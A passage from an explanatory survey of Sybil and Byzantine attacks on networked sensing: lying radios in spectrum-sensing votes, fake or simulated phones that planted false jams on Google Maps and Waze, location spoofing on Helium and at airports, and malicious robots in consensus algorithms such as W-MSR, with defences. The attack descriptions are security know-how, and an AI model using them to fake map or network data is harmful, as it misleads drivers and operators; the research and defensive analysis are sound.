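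where δ is the probability that a liar's report is wrong, which is 1 − ε if it always flips. The centre multiplies these figures across the radios, adds up the results for all sets of liars, weighted by how likely each set is, and picks the sequence with the highest total. With ε = 0.1, a radio that matches the true sequence in one round out of ten is about 43 million times more likely to produce that record if it always flips than if it is honest. The calculation then in effect reverses its reports, which makes them as informative as an honest radio's.

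For this reason, lying every time is not always the attackers' best strategy. A radio that flips half its bits at random sends only noise, so the centre gains nothing by identifying it. The attackers have to choose between depriving the centre of information and pushing it towards a wrong decision, which works only if the centre cannot identify them.

Kallas simulated 20 radios with ε = 0.1 and windows of four and ten rounds. The table gives the share of wrong decisions at the equilibrium, with a plain majority vote for comparison.

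| What the centre knows about the liars | Majority vote | Game, 4 rounds | Game, 10 rounds | Attackers' strategy, 4 rounds | Attackers' strategy, 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each radio lies with probability 0.3 | 7.3% | 3.5% | 3.3% | always flip | always flip |
| Each lies with probability 0.4 | 24% | 19% | 19% | always flip | always flip |
| Each lies with probability 0.45 | 36% | 33% | 33% | always flip | always flip |
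| Exactly 6 lie | 1.7% | 0.04% | 0.01% | flip half | flip half |
| Exactly 8 lie | 12.5% | 0.4% | 0.04% | always flip (82%) or flip half (18%) | flip half (92%) or always flip (8%) |
| Exactly 9 lie | 28% | 5.5% | 0.16% | always flip | either, equally often |
| Fewer than 10 lie | 15% | 2.1% | 0.07% | always flip | always flip (60%) or flip half (40%) |

With exactly nine liars, ten rounds of observation cut the error rate from 28% to 0.16%. Excluding suspicious radios would leave it at 7% with the simple score and 3.7% with the softer score. The centre therefore makes far fewer errors when it uses suspicious reports than when it discards them.

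The first three rows differ greatly from the three below them, although the average number of liars is the same. If each radio lies with probability 0.45, the number of liars varies, and in 25% of networks it is more than ten. In another 16% it is exactly ten, so the centre can only guess. If the centre is always wrong in the first case and wrong half the time in the second, the error rate is 33%, which is what Kallas found. The same calculation gives 19% for a probability of 0.4 and 3.3% for 0.3, again matching the simulations. Nearly all the remaining errors therefore come from networks in which at least half the radios lie, and observing the radios for longer cannot correct these errors.

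Knowing the number of liars therefore helps the centre a great deal, but the assumption that it knows this number is the least realistic part of the study. An operator might reasonably assume that liars are a minority, as in the last row, but would rarely know that there are exactly nine.

The centre also makes more errors when it guesses the attackers' behaviour wrongly. With nine liars and ten rounds, a centre that assumes the liars always flip their bits makes errors in only 0.02% of rounds if it is right, but in 1.7% if they actually flip half. A centre that assumes they flip half makes errors in 0.07% of rounds if it is right and 0.7% if they always flip. At the equilibrium, the centre assumes a flipping rate of 70% or 80%. No attacker uses these rates, but assuming them works tolerably well against both strategies.

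The number of possible sequences doubles with each round, so the full calculation is impractical for long windows. Ten rounds have 1,024 sequences and 30 have more than a billion. Kallas developed an approximation that needs computation proportional to the number of rounds, and tested it with ε = 0.15 and up to 45% liars. Over 30 rounds, it almost cancelled the effect of radios that always flipped. When 45% of the radios lied, the liars' best strategy changed from always flipping to flipping half the time at about 10 rounds if each channel state was independent of the last, and at about 13 if the states followed a pattern that the centre knew.

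Kallas's attackers are fairly simple. They all flip their votes at the same rate and do not coordinate their lies from round to round. Kallas suggests that they could do more damage by lying only when their own measurements suggest a close vote. The equilibrium error rates are therefore the best result against this kind of attacker, and a cleverer one could probably do more harm.

Kailkhura, Brahma and colleagues (2014), in *Distributed Detection in Tree Networks*, instead analyse a game in which one side commits to a strategy first and the other responds. This order seems closer to practice when the centre's rule is part of a published standard, because attackers can read it before they choose how to lie.

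### When the usual assumptions fail

Most of this work assumes that reports reach the centre without errors. Zhang and colleagues dropped that assumption and simulated moving radios whose links to the centre keep changing. They found that the best attack does not require up-to-date knowledge of those links, which is hard to obtain, and that the damage depends mainly on the share of compromised radios. The simple model above is therefore a better guide to the danger than its assumption of perfect links would suggest.

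The assumption that honest nodes err independently matters more. *Securing Cooperative Sensing in UAV Swarms Against Conformity-Driven Byzantine Attacks* (Ren, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulates drones that report to a fusion centre but also imitate their neighbours. An honest drone reports either what it senses or the opposite, and occasionally it copies a neighbour's behaviour. It prefers to copy neighbours that seem to be doing well, which in this model means those that agree with others. It cannot see how a neighbour really behaves, so it judges by whether the neighbour's report matches its own measurement. The attackers never change their behaviour, and over many rounds they draw honest drones into misreporting.

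In this model, misreporting spreads to more than half of the honest drones if and only if the attackers flip more than half their reports. The number of attackers does not affect this threshold. Above it, majority voting and reputation weighting both fail. Reputation scores make the errors worse because they compare each drone with a majority that is now wrong, so the drones that mislead score higher.

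Ren and colleagues' own fusion rule predicts how far the misreporting has spread and adjusts for it. Its accuracy was nearly 100%, and stayed above 99% when its assumed parameters were off by up to 20%. But the rule depends on roughly correct assumptions about how the attackers behave. When most reports are wrong, adjusting correctly means reversing them, and a centre that did this when there was no attack would turn correct reports into wrong ones.

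The threshold also applies only to drones that imitate behaviour. Ren and colleagues exclude the more common protocols in which nodes average what they hear. A centre could probably avoid much of the problem by collecting each drone's own measurement before the drone hears from its neighbours, but the swarms that *Defending Consensus-Based Cooperative Sensing Against Conformity-Driven Byzantine Attacks in 6G UAV Swarm* (2026) considers have no centre.

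Fang, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *Cyber Security of Sensor Systems for State Sequence Estimation*, let the attacker compromise any number of sensors, not only a minority, and choose different ones at every step, which makes reputation scores useless. Their system tracks moving objects such as vehicles. It checks whether each sensor's readings form a path like those in its training data, then whether they fit a prediction from earlier readings it accepted. Against attackers who did not know the method, it performed almost as well as a system told which sensors were compromised. Attackers who knew the method could do more damage, but further checks reduced it.

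This result does not contradict the limit of one half, because the system has training data from before any attack, which no attacker influenced. A vehicle's position also changes gradually, so a false position can conflict with the previous one. A one-bit report about a channel gives the centre much less to compare, because a licence holder may start or stop transmitting at any moment.

A radio network can also check the votes against what happens when a radio acts on them. Zhang and colleagues mention a method that assesses sensors partly by feedback from actual transmissions. If the vote is "free" and a radio then transmits and collides with the licence holder's signal, the collision shows that the vote was wrong. The centre can then lower the scores of every sensor that voted "free", even if they were the majority. A false "in use" result produces no such feedback because nobody transmits.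 To catch greedy radios, the centre would have to use a trusted receiver to listen for longer on some of the channels that the vote has closed.

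## Fake phones on a live traffic map

The radio networks in the previous section have a fixed list of members, so the number of votes to expect at the fusion centre is known in advance. A live traffic map has no such list. Anyone who installs the app becomes a node, and one person can install it many times. This makes the map an easy target for a Sybil attack, in which one attacker poses as many separate nodes.

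### How a map infers a traffic jam

Google Maps estimates current traffic from the combined locations of people who use it to navigate, as Lau (2020) explains in *Google Maps 101*. It uses this estimate and each road's past traffic to predict conditions later in a trip. It also uses local government data and drivers' reports of incidents such as closed lanes. If the app predicts heavy traffic ahead, it automatically finds the driver another route.

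A phone's positions and times show how fast it is moving but not what is carrying it. A phone that covers 200 metres in a minute is moving at 12 km/h, whether it is in a car in heavy traffic, on a bicycle or in a runner's pocket. The map's operator has to guess which from the pattern of movement.

An error on the map can affect people who never use the app. In September 2026, Google Maps showed the A9, a main road in Scotland, as closed when it was open, and sent drivers down a single-track country road. Residents of three villages could not get out, according to *À cause d'un bug, Google Maps envoie de nombreux automobilistes* (Loupia, 2026). The false closure was a mistake, but an attacker could cause the same problem by planting one.

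### Ninety-nine phones in a handcart

In February 2020 the artist Simon Weckert published a video of a walk through Berlin with a handcart of 99 phones. Google Maps showed traffic jams along his route, even on streets without cars. In Android Authority's *One year, 99 phones* (2020), Weckert says the idea came from a May Day demonstration, where the app had shown a crowd of pedestrians as a huge traffic jam.

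Each phone had its own Google account and SIM card. Weckert told Android Authority that he borrowed some of the phones from friends and rented the rest, while Vice reports that he rented them all. They were real phones that reported their true positions and speeds, and the only error was the inference that each was in a vehicle.

Weckert described the trick's limits in an interview summarised in 9to5Google's *Google Maps 'hack' uses 99 smartphones to create virtual traffic jams*. The cart had to keep moving, often up and down the same street, and the jam vanished from the map when a single vehicle using Google Maps drove past. The mean or median speed of all 100 phones would still have indicated a jam. Google does not publish its rule, but it may treat one car at normal speed as strong evidence of a clear road, since nobody can drive fast through a jam. Such a rule works well against a cart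 of slow phones, but it shares a weakness with the AND rule for radio channels, because one fake fast phone could hide a real jam.

Nobody measured whether drivers changed their routes. Weckert told Vice only that he had a "subjective feeling" that traffic had changed. Google did not dispute the demonstration, and replied that it could tell cars from motorcycles in several countries but hadn't "quite cracked traveling by wagon". Others later repeated the trick, in one case with only 20 phones.

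### Simulated cars in Waze

An attacker can also simulate the phones in software. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services*, tested this on Waze, a navigation app that Google owns. They first fed invented routes to emulators, programs that imitate a whole phone, but a laptop could run only ten emulators. They then wrote small programs that sent the same messages as the app, and one server ran 1,000 of them using 2% of its processing power. To avoid misleading real drivers, they worked on empty roads at night and stopped if another user came near.

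One simulated phone could report an accident, a hazard or a road closure at any of the more than 50 places tested. The report stayed on the map for about 30 minutes. Two users in a row had to mark it as "not there" to remove it, and another fake phone could prevent the removal by thanking the first for the report. Google Maps copied false accidents and roadworks from Waze without checking them, but it did not copy false congestion.

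On an empty road, one slow simulated car was enough to make the map show a jam. This worked on all 18 roads in a follow-up test across five US states and British Columbia. In the largest test, 1,000 simulated cars drove along a Texas highway at 15 mph for an hour. The jam appeared on the map after five minutes and stayed there for the rest of the test, even though all the cars shared one internet address. *Exploiting Social Navigation* (2014) had already demonstrated a Sybil attack on a location service, but with at most 15 emulators.

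Wang and colleagues had trouble reaching the Waze team, but eventually got their results to it. The version of their paper presented in 2016 describes an app update from that April, after which Waze collected locations only while a user was driving and hid the start and end of each trip. The update did little to prevent false jams, but it addressed another problem the researchers had found, that fake phones could follow real drivers around. Waze's documentation said the aim was to save energy.

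### Outvoting the drivers on one road

To fake a traffic jam on Waze, which had about 50 million users in 2013, an attacker only has to outnumber the real phones on one stretch of road for a few minutes. Wang and colleagues found that Waze showed a jam on a highway when its speed estimate fell below 40 mph. If four real phones pass at 60 mph, the attacker can add fake ones at 10 mph to pull the estimate below that threshold.

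They also inferred how Waze combined the reports, by sending groups of slow and fast simulated cars past the same point. The result fitted this formula:

estimate = (majority's speed × size of majority + mean speed × size of minority) / number of cars.

| Fake phones | Mean (mph) | Median (mph) | Inferred Waze rule (mph) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 3 | 38.6 | 60 | 50.8 |
| 4 | 35 | 35 | 22.5 or 47.5, depending on how it breaks the tie |
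| 5 | 32.2 | 10 | 19.9 |

Three fake phones are enough to make the map show a jam if it uses the mean, but not if it uses the median or the Waze rule. With five, all three methods show a jam, and the median is exactly the speed the attacker chose. Honest users on other roads don't affect the result, so five fake phones are enough here even though they are only one ten-millionth of 50 million users.

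If 400 honest phones passed in the same period, the attacker would need about 400 fakes, which the server in the Waze experiment could easily supply. An operator that ignored jams unusual for the road would also miss those caused by real accidents. If it discarded every report that conflicts with others, an attacker could disable the service by sending contradictory data, as Wang and colleagues point out.

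*PRADA* (2024) describes attackers who send a navigation service false requests for directions, without needing to make fake phones appear on the road. The service plans for trips that nobody will make and directs real drivers elsewhere.

### Why identities need an authority or a cost

Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack*, argued in 2002 that this problem is almost unavoidable in an open network. A computer knows distant devices only through their messages. Without outside help, two identities can prove that they belong to different devices only by completing a task that one device could not, such as solving two hard puzzles before a deadline. Douceur proved four limits on such tests:

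1. An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest device that the network admits can pass as ρ devices. If an old phone must be able to solve the puzzle, a server 1,000 times as fast can pass as 1,000 phones.
2. If the network tests identities at different times, the attacker can use the same computer for each test and create any number of identities.
3. If a newcomer needs q existing members to vouch for it, q dishonest members can admit any number of invented ones.
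4. If honest members test newcomers at different times, one weak attacker can present a different identity to each group of q members. With 100 honest members and q = 5, the attacker gets 20 identities.

Douceur concluded that a large network needs a trusted authority to ensure that each participant has only one identity. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that Douceur offers no method for doing so. In practice, an authority has to check something scarce, such as a passport, a phone number, a piece of hardware or money. Requiring this for each identity limits the number of fakes but does not rule them out. A strict enough requirement makes 1,000 fakes impractical, but an attacker needs only five to fool the map on a quiet road.

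### Accounts, hardware and deposits

Verifying accounts is the simplest way to make fake phones harder to create. A program written by Wang and colleagues could register 1,000 Waze accounts a day. Waze then added text-message verification, but attackers could still register through older versions of its interface or use disposable phone numbers. A passport check would be much harder to evade, but it would link every trip to a legal name and exclude people without papers, which seems unjustified for a traffic map.

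Device attestation checks the phone instead of its owner. A chip in the phone uses a secret key to sign a statement that the device is genuine and the app is unmodified. The operator rejects reports without a valid statement, which would block 1,000 fake phones simulated on a server unless the attacker had extracted keys from real phones. Douceur points out that keys built into hardware still rely on a trusted authority, here whoever issues or certifies them.

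Attestation is meant to prevent the kind of abuse alleged in a Mumbai case. Kuchik reported in *Mumbai Porter App Scam* (November 2026) that police had opened a case against four people over 17 fake versions of a delivery company's driver app. The company suspects that about 2,856 drivers and vendors used the fakes, which it says let suspended users keep taking orders. The four allegedly charged 400 rupees a month.

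Attestation can exclude people who have old phones or have modified their operating systems. It also does not prove where a phone is or what is carrying it. Weckert's 99 phones would have passed, and so would a genuine phone that receives false GPS signals. Wang and colleagues considered tamper-proof location hardware but rejected it because it would be expensive and work only if every device had it.

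An operator could instead require a refundable deposit and keep the money if it catches the user cheating. A $10 deposit per phone would tie up $10,000 for an attacker with 1,000 fake phones, but only $50 for an attacker with five. Many honest users would probably refuse to pay a deposit for an app that used to be free, which would make the attack easier. If three of the four honest drivers in the table deleted the app, two fake phones would be enough to outnumber the remaining honest one.

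### Proof that two phones met

Wang and colleagues proposed a defence that relies on simulated cars never being physically near real ones. When two phones appear to be close together, the server has one broadcast a random code over Wi-Fi and the other repeat it. In highway tests at about 65 mph, this worked 98% of the time when the cars were less than 80 metres apart, and less than 10% of the time beyond 140 metres.

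Each success adds a link between two phones to a graph, and repeated meetings strengthen the link. An attacker can freely link fake phones to each other by passing the codes between them, but can link them to honest users only through real phones that the attacker carries around.

An existing algorithm, SybilRank, then looks for groups with few links to the rest of the network. It starts by assigning all the trust to a few trusted nodes, such as Wi-Fi access points in hotels. At each step, every node passes its trust to its neighbours in proportion to the strength of the links. If an honest driver has had 50 encounters, one of them with the attacker's phone, that phone receives 2% of the driver's trust, and all the fakes behind it share what it receives. After a few steps, the algorithm divides each node's trust by the total strength of its links and ranks the nodes by the result.

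Wang and colleagues tested this on a simulated graph of 10,000 honest users. They measured accuracy as the probability that a random fake ranks below a random honest user, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Fake phones | Real phones linking them to honest users | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | above 0.983 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 500 | about 0.5 |

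An attacker therefore needs roughly one real phone for every two fakes to defeat the method. This is a large improvement in security over a system that lets one server run 1,000 fakes. But the method is less accurate at detecting small groups of fakes, which are enough to distort the map on quiet roads. The researchers also simulated the graph because they had no suitable data on real encounters.

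Even a perfect ranking can lead to wrongful exclusions. In one analysis, Wang and colleagues treated the lowest 10% of nodes as fake. At least 100 of those 1,100 nodes, out of 11,000 in total, would be honest users. A new user who has not met anyone starts with no trust, and people who mostly drive on empty roads may build it slowly.

The method also gives the operator a record of who was near whom. Waze users lose fairly little additional privacy, because Waze already collects their positions, but other services may not collect them. *GPoS* (2025), a proposal for spreading control of a blockchain more widely around the world, mentions earlier work on location checks based on zero-knowledge proofs, which let a device prove a claim about its location without revealing anything more.

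Weckert's phones would probably have passed this test too, since they could exchange codes with real cars, but their shared movement might have exposed them. Khan, Utsho and Jahan (2026), in *A Robust Framework for Sybil Attack Detection in Vehicular Ad Hoc Networks*, detect fake vehicles by grouping similar GPS tracks. They warn that existing methods raise false alarms when honest vehicles' tracks overlap with those of fakes. The phones of thirty passengers on a slow bus would produce tracks much like those from a handcart full of phones.

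### Networks that pay for locations

Some networks pay people to host equipment or share data, which gives hosts and contributors a reason to invent nodes. Helium rewards people with digital tokens for running wireless hotspots. According to RAKwireless, a hotspot maker, the monthly rewards for coverage come from a fixed pool, so cheats take tokens from honest hosts. If 100 hotspots share 1,000 tokens equally, each receives 10. If an attacker adds 25 false hotspots, each hotspot receives 8 and the attacker collects 200.

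Helium's hotspots check each other's coverage by exchanging radio beacons, a form of proof of encounter. 3Roam's *Helium Hotspot Spoofing and the Deny List* explains that hosts got round this by registering their hotspots at a remote place where nobody else had one, so that only their own devices checked each other. Hotspots in China could appear to be in Belgium. This is an example of Douceur's third limit. A method like SybilRank should catch such a group if the group has no links to a trusted node, but it would also penalise an honest host in a remote area, where new coverage may be most useful.

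Helium publishes a list of suspect hotspots. Helium's *Denylist Beta* tells hosts to check their registered location and lets those who believe they are honest ask for further analysis. HeliumGeek's *Understanding HIP131 and Its Impact on Your Mobile PoC Rewards* describes a later rule that targets inaccurate locations in the company's mobile phone network.

That network also paid subscribers to share their phones' locations. CoinDesk (2023) calculated in December that two days of rewards covered the $20 monthly fee. At that rate, an account would earn about $300 a month, so each additional identity was profitable. The number of digital wallets receiving rewards more than doubled in a week, to over 6,700. CoinMarketCap's *Helium Mobile Tweaks Rewards Rules Amid Surge in Signups and Reward Farming* reported that the operator responded by making new subscribers wait eight days before claiming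 rewards. The delay gave the operator time to inspect accounts, but an extra account could still be profitable.

Since 1 October 2025, subscribers can no longer earn points by sharing their location and must earn them by using mobile data, according to Helium Mobile's *Do I need to turn off Location Sharing?* Data use is probably harder to fake, because it passes through network equipment that can measure it. For hotspots, *A Survey of Decentralized Physical Infrastructure Network, Research Directions, and Open Challenges* (2026) recommends checking coverage claims against independent physical measurements. An operator could send someone with a receiver to a random sample of sites. This would cost more than an automatic check but would not depend on the hosts' reports.

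Where work is assigned by location, a worker can make money by faking a single position, without creating extra identities. Uber drivers at Los Angeles airport used apps that sent false locations to jump the queue for passengers, and Uber told LAist that it had deactivated a couple of dozen accounts. Deactivation is a severe penalty, since a false location may come from an honest driver's faulty GPS. In a notice to drivers at Seattle-Tacoma airport, Uber promises warnings before deactivation. But in April 2026 an organisation of about 20,000 app-based workers sued the company, alleging that deactivated drivers do not get the appeals process that California law requires (Wallace, 2026). The suit concerns deactivations in general, not only those for false locations.

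## Robot teams that must agree without a central computer

Most of the networks described so far send their reports to a fusion centre, but a team of robots often has none. Robots that search a collapsed building or fly in formation may be out of range of any base, so each exchanges messages only with the robots near it. This avoids a single point of failure like the server in Chernobyl. But each robot must then assess its neighbours on its own, and honest robots can spread the effect of a false value.

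Such a team usually has to agree on a number, for example a speed, a heading or the coordinate of a meeting point. Engineers call this consensus.

### Repeated averaging

In the standard method, each robot starts with its own value and sends it to its neighbours. It then replaces its value with a weighted average of that value and the ones it has heard, and repeats this many times. For robot i, the rule is

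xᵢ(t + 1) = Σ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t),

where the sum covers the robot itself and its neighbours, and the weights are positive and add up to 1. If three robots all hear each other, use equal weights and start at 10, 12 and 17, they all hold 13 after one round. A larger team in which robots hear only some of the others needs more rounds, but its values still converge as long as the links join the whole team.

A robot that never changes its value can make the whole team converge to that value, as LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013) explain in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*. Suppose two honest robots start at 10 and a third always reports 100. If the honest robots average all three values with equal weights, they move to (10 + 10 + 100)/3 = 40, then to 60, then to about 73. Each round closes a third of the remaining gap to 100, so after ten rounds they are above 98.

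A fusion centre that took the mean of the same three reports would get 40. Repeated averaging does worse because the honest robots replace part of their original values in every round, while the third robot never changes its own. The attack takes no skill, since a robot whose software has frozen could do the same damage.

Zhang and Sundaram (2011), in *Robustness of Information Diffusion Algorithms to Locally Bounded Adversaries*, point out that an attacker can mislead robots even if they defend themselves by ignoring any value more than a fixed distance from their own. The attacker can wait until the honest robots nearly agree, then slowly shift the value it reports. If the limit is 1 and the team has settled at 12, the attacker reports 12.9, waits for the others to follow, and then reports a slightly higher value.

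### Dropping the extreme values

Zhang and Sundaram proposed a filter without a fixed limit, the Weighted-Mean-Subsequence-Reduced algorithm, or W-MSR. Each robot assumes that at most F of its neighbours are lying. In every round it does the following:

1. It sorts the values it has heard from its neighbours.
2. It drops the F highest of the values above its own, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
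3. It drops the F lowest of the values below its own, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
4. It averages the remaining values with its own.

Suppose a robot at 12 receives the values 10, 11, 13 and 100. With F = 1, it drops 10 and 100, averages 11, 12 and 13, and stays at 12. Without the filter, it would have moved to 29.2. The filter also stops the slow drift. If the honest robots all hold 12 and an attacker reports 12.9, they drop 12.9 because it is the highest value above their own.

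If no robot has more than F lying neighbours, W-MSR keeps the honest robots' values within the range of their starting values on any network. Any value above the highest honest one must come from a lying robot. Each robot receives at most F such values and drops the F highest, so it discards all of them.

The attacker can still strongly influence which value the honest nodes agree on within the range of their starting values. LeBlanc and colleagues simulated a network of 14 nodes with starting values between 0 and 1, in which the best-connected node was malicious. The attack pushed the honest values out of that range and prevented agreement when the nodes used plain averaging. The honest nodes did agree when they used W-MSR, but an attacker could still have drawn them to any value between 0 and 1 by starting at that value and never changing it. If the honest robots' first headings range from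 north to east, the attacker can steer the team to any heading in between. Like the median, W-MSR protects a team best when its honest members nearly agree from the start.

### Why many links may not be enough

Honest robots that stay in range may still never agree. LeBlanc and colleagues show this with eight robots in two groups of four, where each robot is linked to the other three in its group and to two in the other group. The network is well linked by the traditional measure of connectivity, since cutting it in two would require removing five robots.

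If the first group starts at 10 and the second at 20, with F = 2, the team never agrees, even when no robot lies. Each robot in the first group hears three values of 10 and two of 20, so it drops both 20s and stays at 10. Each robot in the second group drops both 10s and stays at 20.

With F = 1, each robot keeps one value from the other group. After one round, the first group moves to 12 and the second to 18, and they continue to converge. If F is too low, a false value can stay in the average, and if it is too high, the filter can prevent even an all-honest team from agreeing.

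The gap between connectivity and robustness can be much larger. *Robustness and Algebraic Connectivity of Random Interdependent Networks* (2015) describes a network that splits only after losing a quarter of its nodes, yet W-MSR cannot guarantee agreement there against even one node that sends false values. Such networks may be unusual, since Zhang, Fata and Sundaram (2012) found in *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* that high connectivity and robustness largely coincide in common models of random networks. But robots do not position themselves at random, and a team that splits to pass an obstacle on both sides could look much like the two groups of four.

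W-MSR needs individual robots to hear from enough neighbours outside their own group. LeBlanc and colleagues call the required property (r, s)-robustness. For any two separate groups of robots, either every robot in one group must have at least r neighbours outside that group, or at least s robots across the two groups must each have at least r neighbours outside their own group.

Formally, let S₁ and S₂ be nonempty sets of nodes with no node in common, and let Xₖ be the set of nodes in Sₖ with at least r neighbours outside Sₖ. The network is (r, s)-robust if, for every such pair, at least one of these conditions holds:

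|X₁| = |S₁|, or |X₂| = |S₂|, or |X₁| + |X₂| ≥ s.

LeBlanc and colleagues proved that W-MSR guarantees agreement within the honest range despite any F malicious robots if and only if the network is (F + 1, F + 1)-robust. A malicious robot may report any value but sends the same one to all its neighbours, as in a radio broadcast. A robot with F + 1 neighbours outside its group keeps at least one of their values after dropping F, so it moves towards them. Requiring F + 1 such robots ensures that at least one is honest. The network of eight tolerates one malicious robot, but it cannot tolerate two because no robot has three neighbours outside its group of four.

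If every robot can hear every other robot, the condition reduces to having at least 2F + 1 robots. If liars can also send different values to different neighbours, the minimum rises to 3F + 1, the bound from Lamport and colleagues.

The theorem assumes that the same robots stay malicious throughout. *Resilient Consensus Against Mobile Malicious Agents* (2020) shows that an attacker who takes over one robot after another can easily defeat a filter designed for a fixed set of malicious robots.

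### The price in links and computation

Other methods need only a connectivity of 2F + 1, but each robot must know the network's layout beyond its own neighbours and do much more computation. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control Systems* (2022) describes the stronger condition as a trade-off for an algorithm that is practical to compute.

*Resilient Consensus via Voronoi Communication Graphs* (2022) notes that checking this condition is coNP-complete, which means that no known method is fast for every large network. A direct check has to go through every pair of non-overlapping groups of robots, about 2.4 million pairs in a team of 14 and about 100 trillion in a team of 30.

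A designer can avoid the check by building the network one robot at a time. LeBlanc and colleagues proved that an (r, s)-robust network stays (r, s)-robust if each new robot hears at least r + s − 1 existing ones, which is 2F + 1 robots when F are malicious. A team that starts with 2F + 1 robots that all hear each other and grows to 30 in this way needs (2F + 1)(29 − F) links. The table gives this number for one, two and five malicious robots, and for 14 it gives the minimum number of links that Lee and Panagou (2025) derived in *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness*.

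| Malicious robots tolerated, out of 30 | Links | Share of the 435 possible links |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84 | 19% |
| 2 | 135 | 31% |
| 5 | 264 | 61% |
| 14 | 428 | 98% |

W-MSR can tolerate at most 14 lying robots in a team of 30. Even the best possible design for this saves only seven links compared with connecting every robot to every other, and with an odd number of robots it saves none. Lee and Panagou's design needs 323 links to meet a weaker goal, tolerating up to seven lying neighbours per robot.

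They tested their designs in simulations with 49 and 50 nodes. The honest nodes agreed despite 12 attackers in the sparser design and 24 in the denser one. In teams of nine and ten, removing a single link was enough to prevent agreement. The work is probably more useful for showing the minimum number of links a team needs than for reducing that number, because it proves that withstanding attackers who make up nearly half the team requires nearly every possible link.

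Temporary link losses do less harm because W-MSR still works if the network regains the required robustness at regular intervals. LeBlanc and colleagues removed about half of the links in nine out of every ten rounds of their simulation, and the network still reached agreement, but more slowly.

### Keeping enough neighbours while moving

Links between robots appear and disappear as the robots move, so nobody can set the network's layout in advance. *Distributed Resilience-Aware Control in Multi-Robot Networks* (Lee and Panagou, 2025) replaces the hard check of the network with one that each robot can do by counting its neighbours. In a team of n robots, W-MSR succeeds if every honest robot always has at least F + ⌊n/2⌋ neighbours, where ⌊n/2⌋ is n/2 rounded down.

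When all robots meet this threshold, the result follows from counting neighbours. The smaller of any two separate groups has at most ⌊n/2⌋ members, so a robot in it has at most ⌊n/2⌋ − 1 neighbours in its own group and at least F + 1 outside. Lee and Panagou argue that it is enough for the honest robots to meet the threshold. In the network of eight, each robot has five neighbours, which is enough for one liar, but two liars would require six.

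Each robot follows its planned route unless a movement would leave any robot with too few neighbours or risk a collision. In that case, the robot changes the movement as little as possible to satisfy a mathematical constraint called a control barrier function. To apply this constraint, the robots tell each other how well connected they are, and attackers can also falsify those values.

Lee and Panagou simulated 11 robots with a radio range of 3 metres. Two were malicious, so each honest robot needed seven neighbours. The robots' planned routes led in four directions, which would have broken up the network, but the constraint stopped them from spreading too far, and the honest robots agreed. When the malicious robots understated their connections, the honest ones stayed closer to them and the team became more compact. When the malicious robots overstated their connections, the team spread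 out more and one malicious robot had fewer than seven neighbours, but the honest robots still agreed.

The guarantee covers only malicious robots that follow the same movement rules as the others and misstate their connections by a constant amount. Lee and Panagou argue that unusual movements would expose an attacker, and they leave physical attacks to future work. But exposure may not deter an attacker who only needs to break up the team once.

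The method also requires the robots to stay close together. In a team of 100 with up to five that may send false information, each honest robot has to stay in radio range of 55 others. That may work for a formation, but not for searching a large area.

### Trust from the radio signal

W-MSR assesses robots only by the values they send. A receiver can also examine the radio signal that carries a value. According to *Multi-Agent Trustworthy Consensus under Random Dynamic Attacks* (Akgün, Aydın and colleagues, 2025), a signal's direction can reveal a robot that misreports its location, and signals that are not distinct from one another can reveal a Sybil attack.

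Each transmission gives the receiver a trust reading between 0 and 1, where a reading above 1/2 suggests an honest sender. The receiver subtracts 1/2 from each reading, adds up the results for each neighbour, and trusts that neighbour as long as the total is not negative. The total does not depend on the reported values, unlike the reputation scores in the radio networks, which compared each report with the majority's and so could be influenced by liars' votes. Akgün and colleagues cite a proof that honest robots can agree even when most of the team is malicious.

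*Confidence Boosts Trust-Based Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Robot Systems* (Ballotta, Vékássy and colleagues, 2025) guarantees agreement without requiring dense links or a limit on the number of dishonest robots. The guarantee holds if the honest robots can reach agreement using only the links among themselves, the trust readings are right on average, and senders cannot manipulate those readings.

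Individual readings can still be wrong. In the simulation by Ballotta and colleagues, about 40% of the readings for malicious vehicles and 35% of those for honest ones were wrong. At these error rates, a receiver would still trust a malicious neighbour about 22% of the time after ten transmissions and about 1% after 100. By then the false values have already entered the averages and changed the final result.

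Their remedy is to let each robot hold on to its starting value until it has had time to judge its neighbours:

x(t + 1) = λ(t) x(0) + (1 − λ(t)) × (average of its own and its trusted neighbours' values).

The number λ(t) starts near 1 and falls towards 0. A robot that started at 12 and wrongly trusts a liar may compute an average of 29.2, but with λ = 0.9 it moves only to 13.7. If λ falls slowly, the final value is more accurate but the team takes longer to agree.

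Ballotta and colleagues simulated two columns of ten honest vehicles that had to agree on a common speed in order to merge. Ten malicious vehicles always reported 40, the top of the permitted range. Each honest vehicle had two honest and two malicious neighbours, and removing any link between honest vehicles would have split the honest group. W-MSR is unsuitable for such a sparse network, so they compared their method with an earlier one, in which the vehicles only collect trust readings for 200 steps and then start averaging. Over 1,000 runs, the final speed differed from the one the honest vehicles would have chosen alone by an average of 0.14 with the earlier method and 0.027 with the new one. In the runs that missed this speed by more than 0.1, the average error was 4.1 with the earlier method and 0.58 with the new one.

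If the readings are wrong on average, a robot may misjudge a neighbour forever and the guarantee no longer holds. The readings must also test the information being falsified. Signal direction can expose a false position, but a captured robot could still report a false speed while transmitting under its own name from its true position.

### Attackers who lie only some of the time

An attacker can also keep its trust total positive by behaving well most of the time. In the simulation by Ballotta and colleagues, the average reading was 0.60 for honest vehicles and about 0.43 for malicious ones. If a robot lied in a fifth of its transmissions and got the lower average only for those, its overall average would be about 0.57. That is above 1/2, so a receiver with the fixed threshold would almost certainly end up trusting it permanently.

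Akgün and colleagues instead compare each neighbour with the most trusted one, and allow a difference that changes over time. In this example, the totals of an honest robot and the occasional liar would differ by about 34 after 1,000 transmissions, while chance alone would typically cause a difference of about 12. They prove that the receiver eventually stops making mistakes, although nobody can say in advance when, and that the honest robots then agree. They tested the method in numerical simulations. The proof assumes that all honest neighbours have the same average trust reading. An honest robot with a poor signal behind a wall might have a different average, and its neighbours could then mistake it for an attacker.

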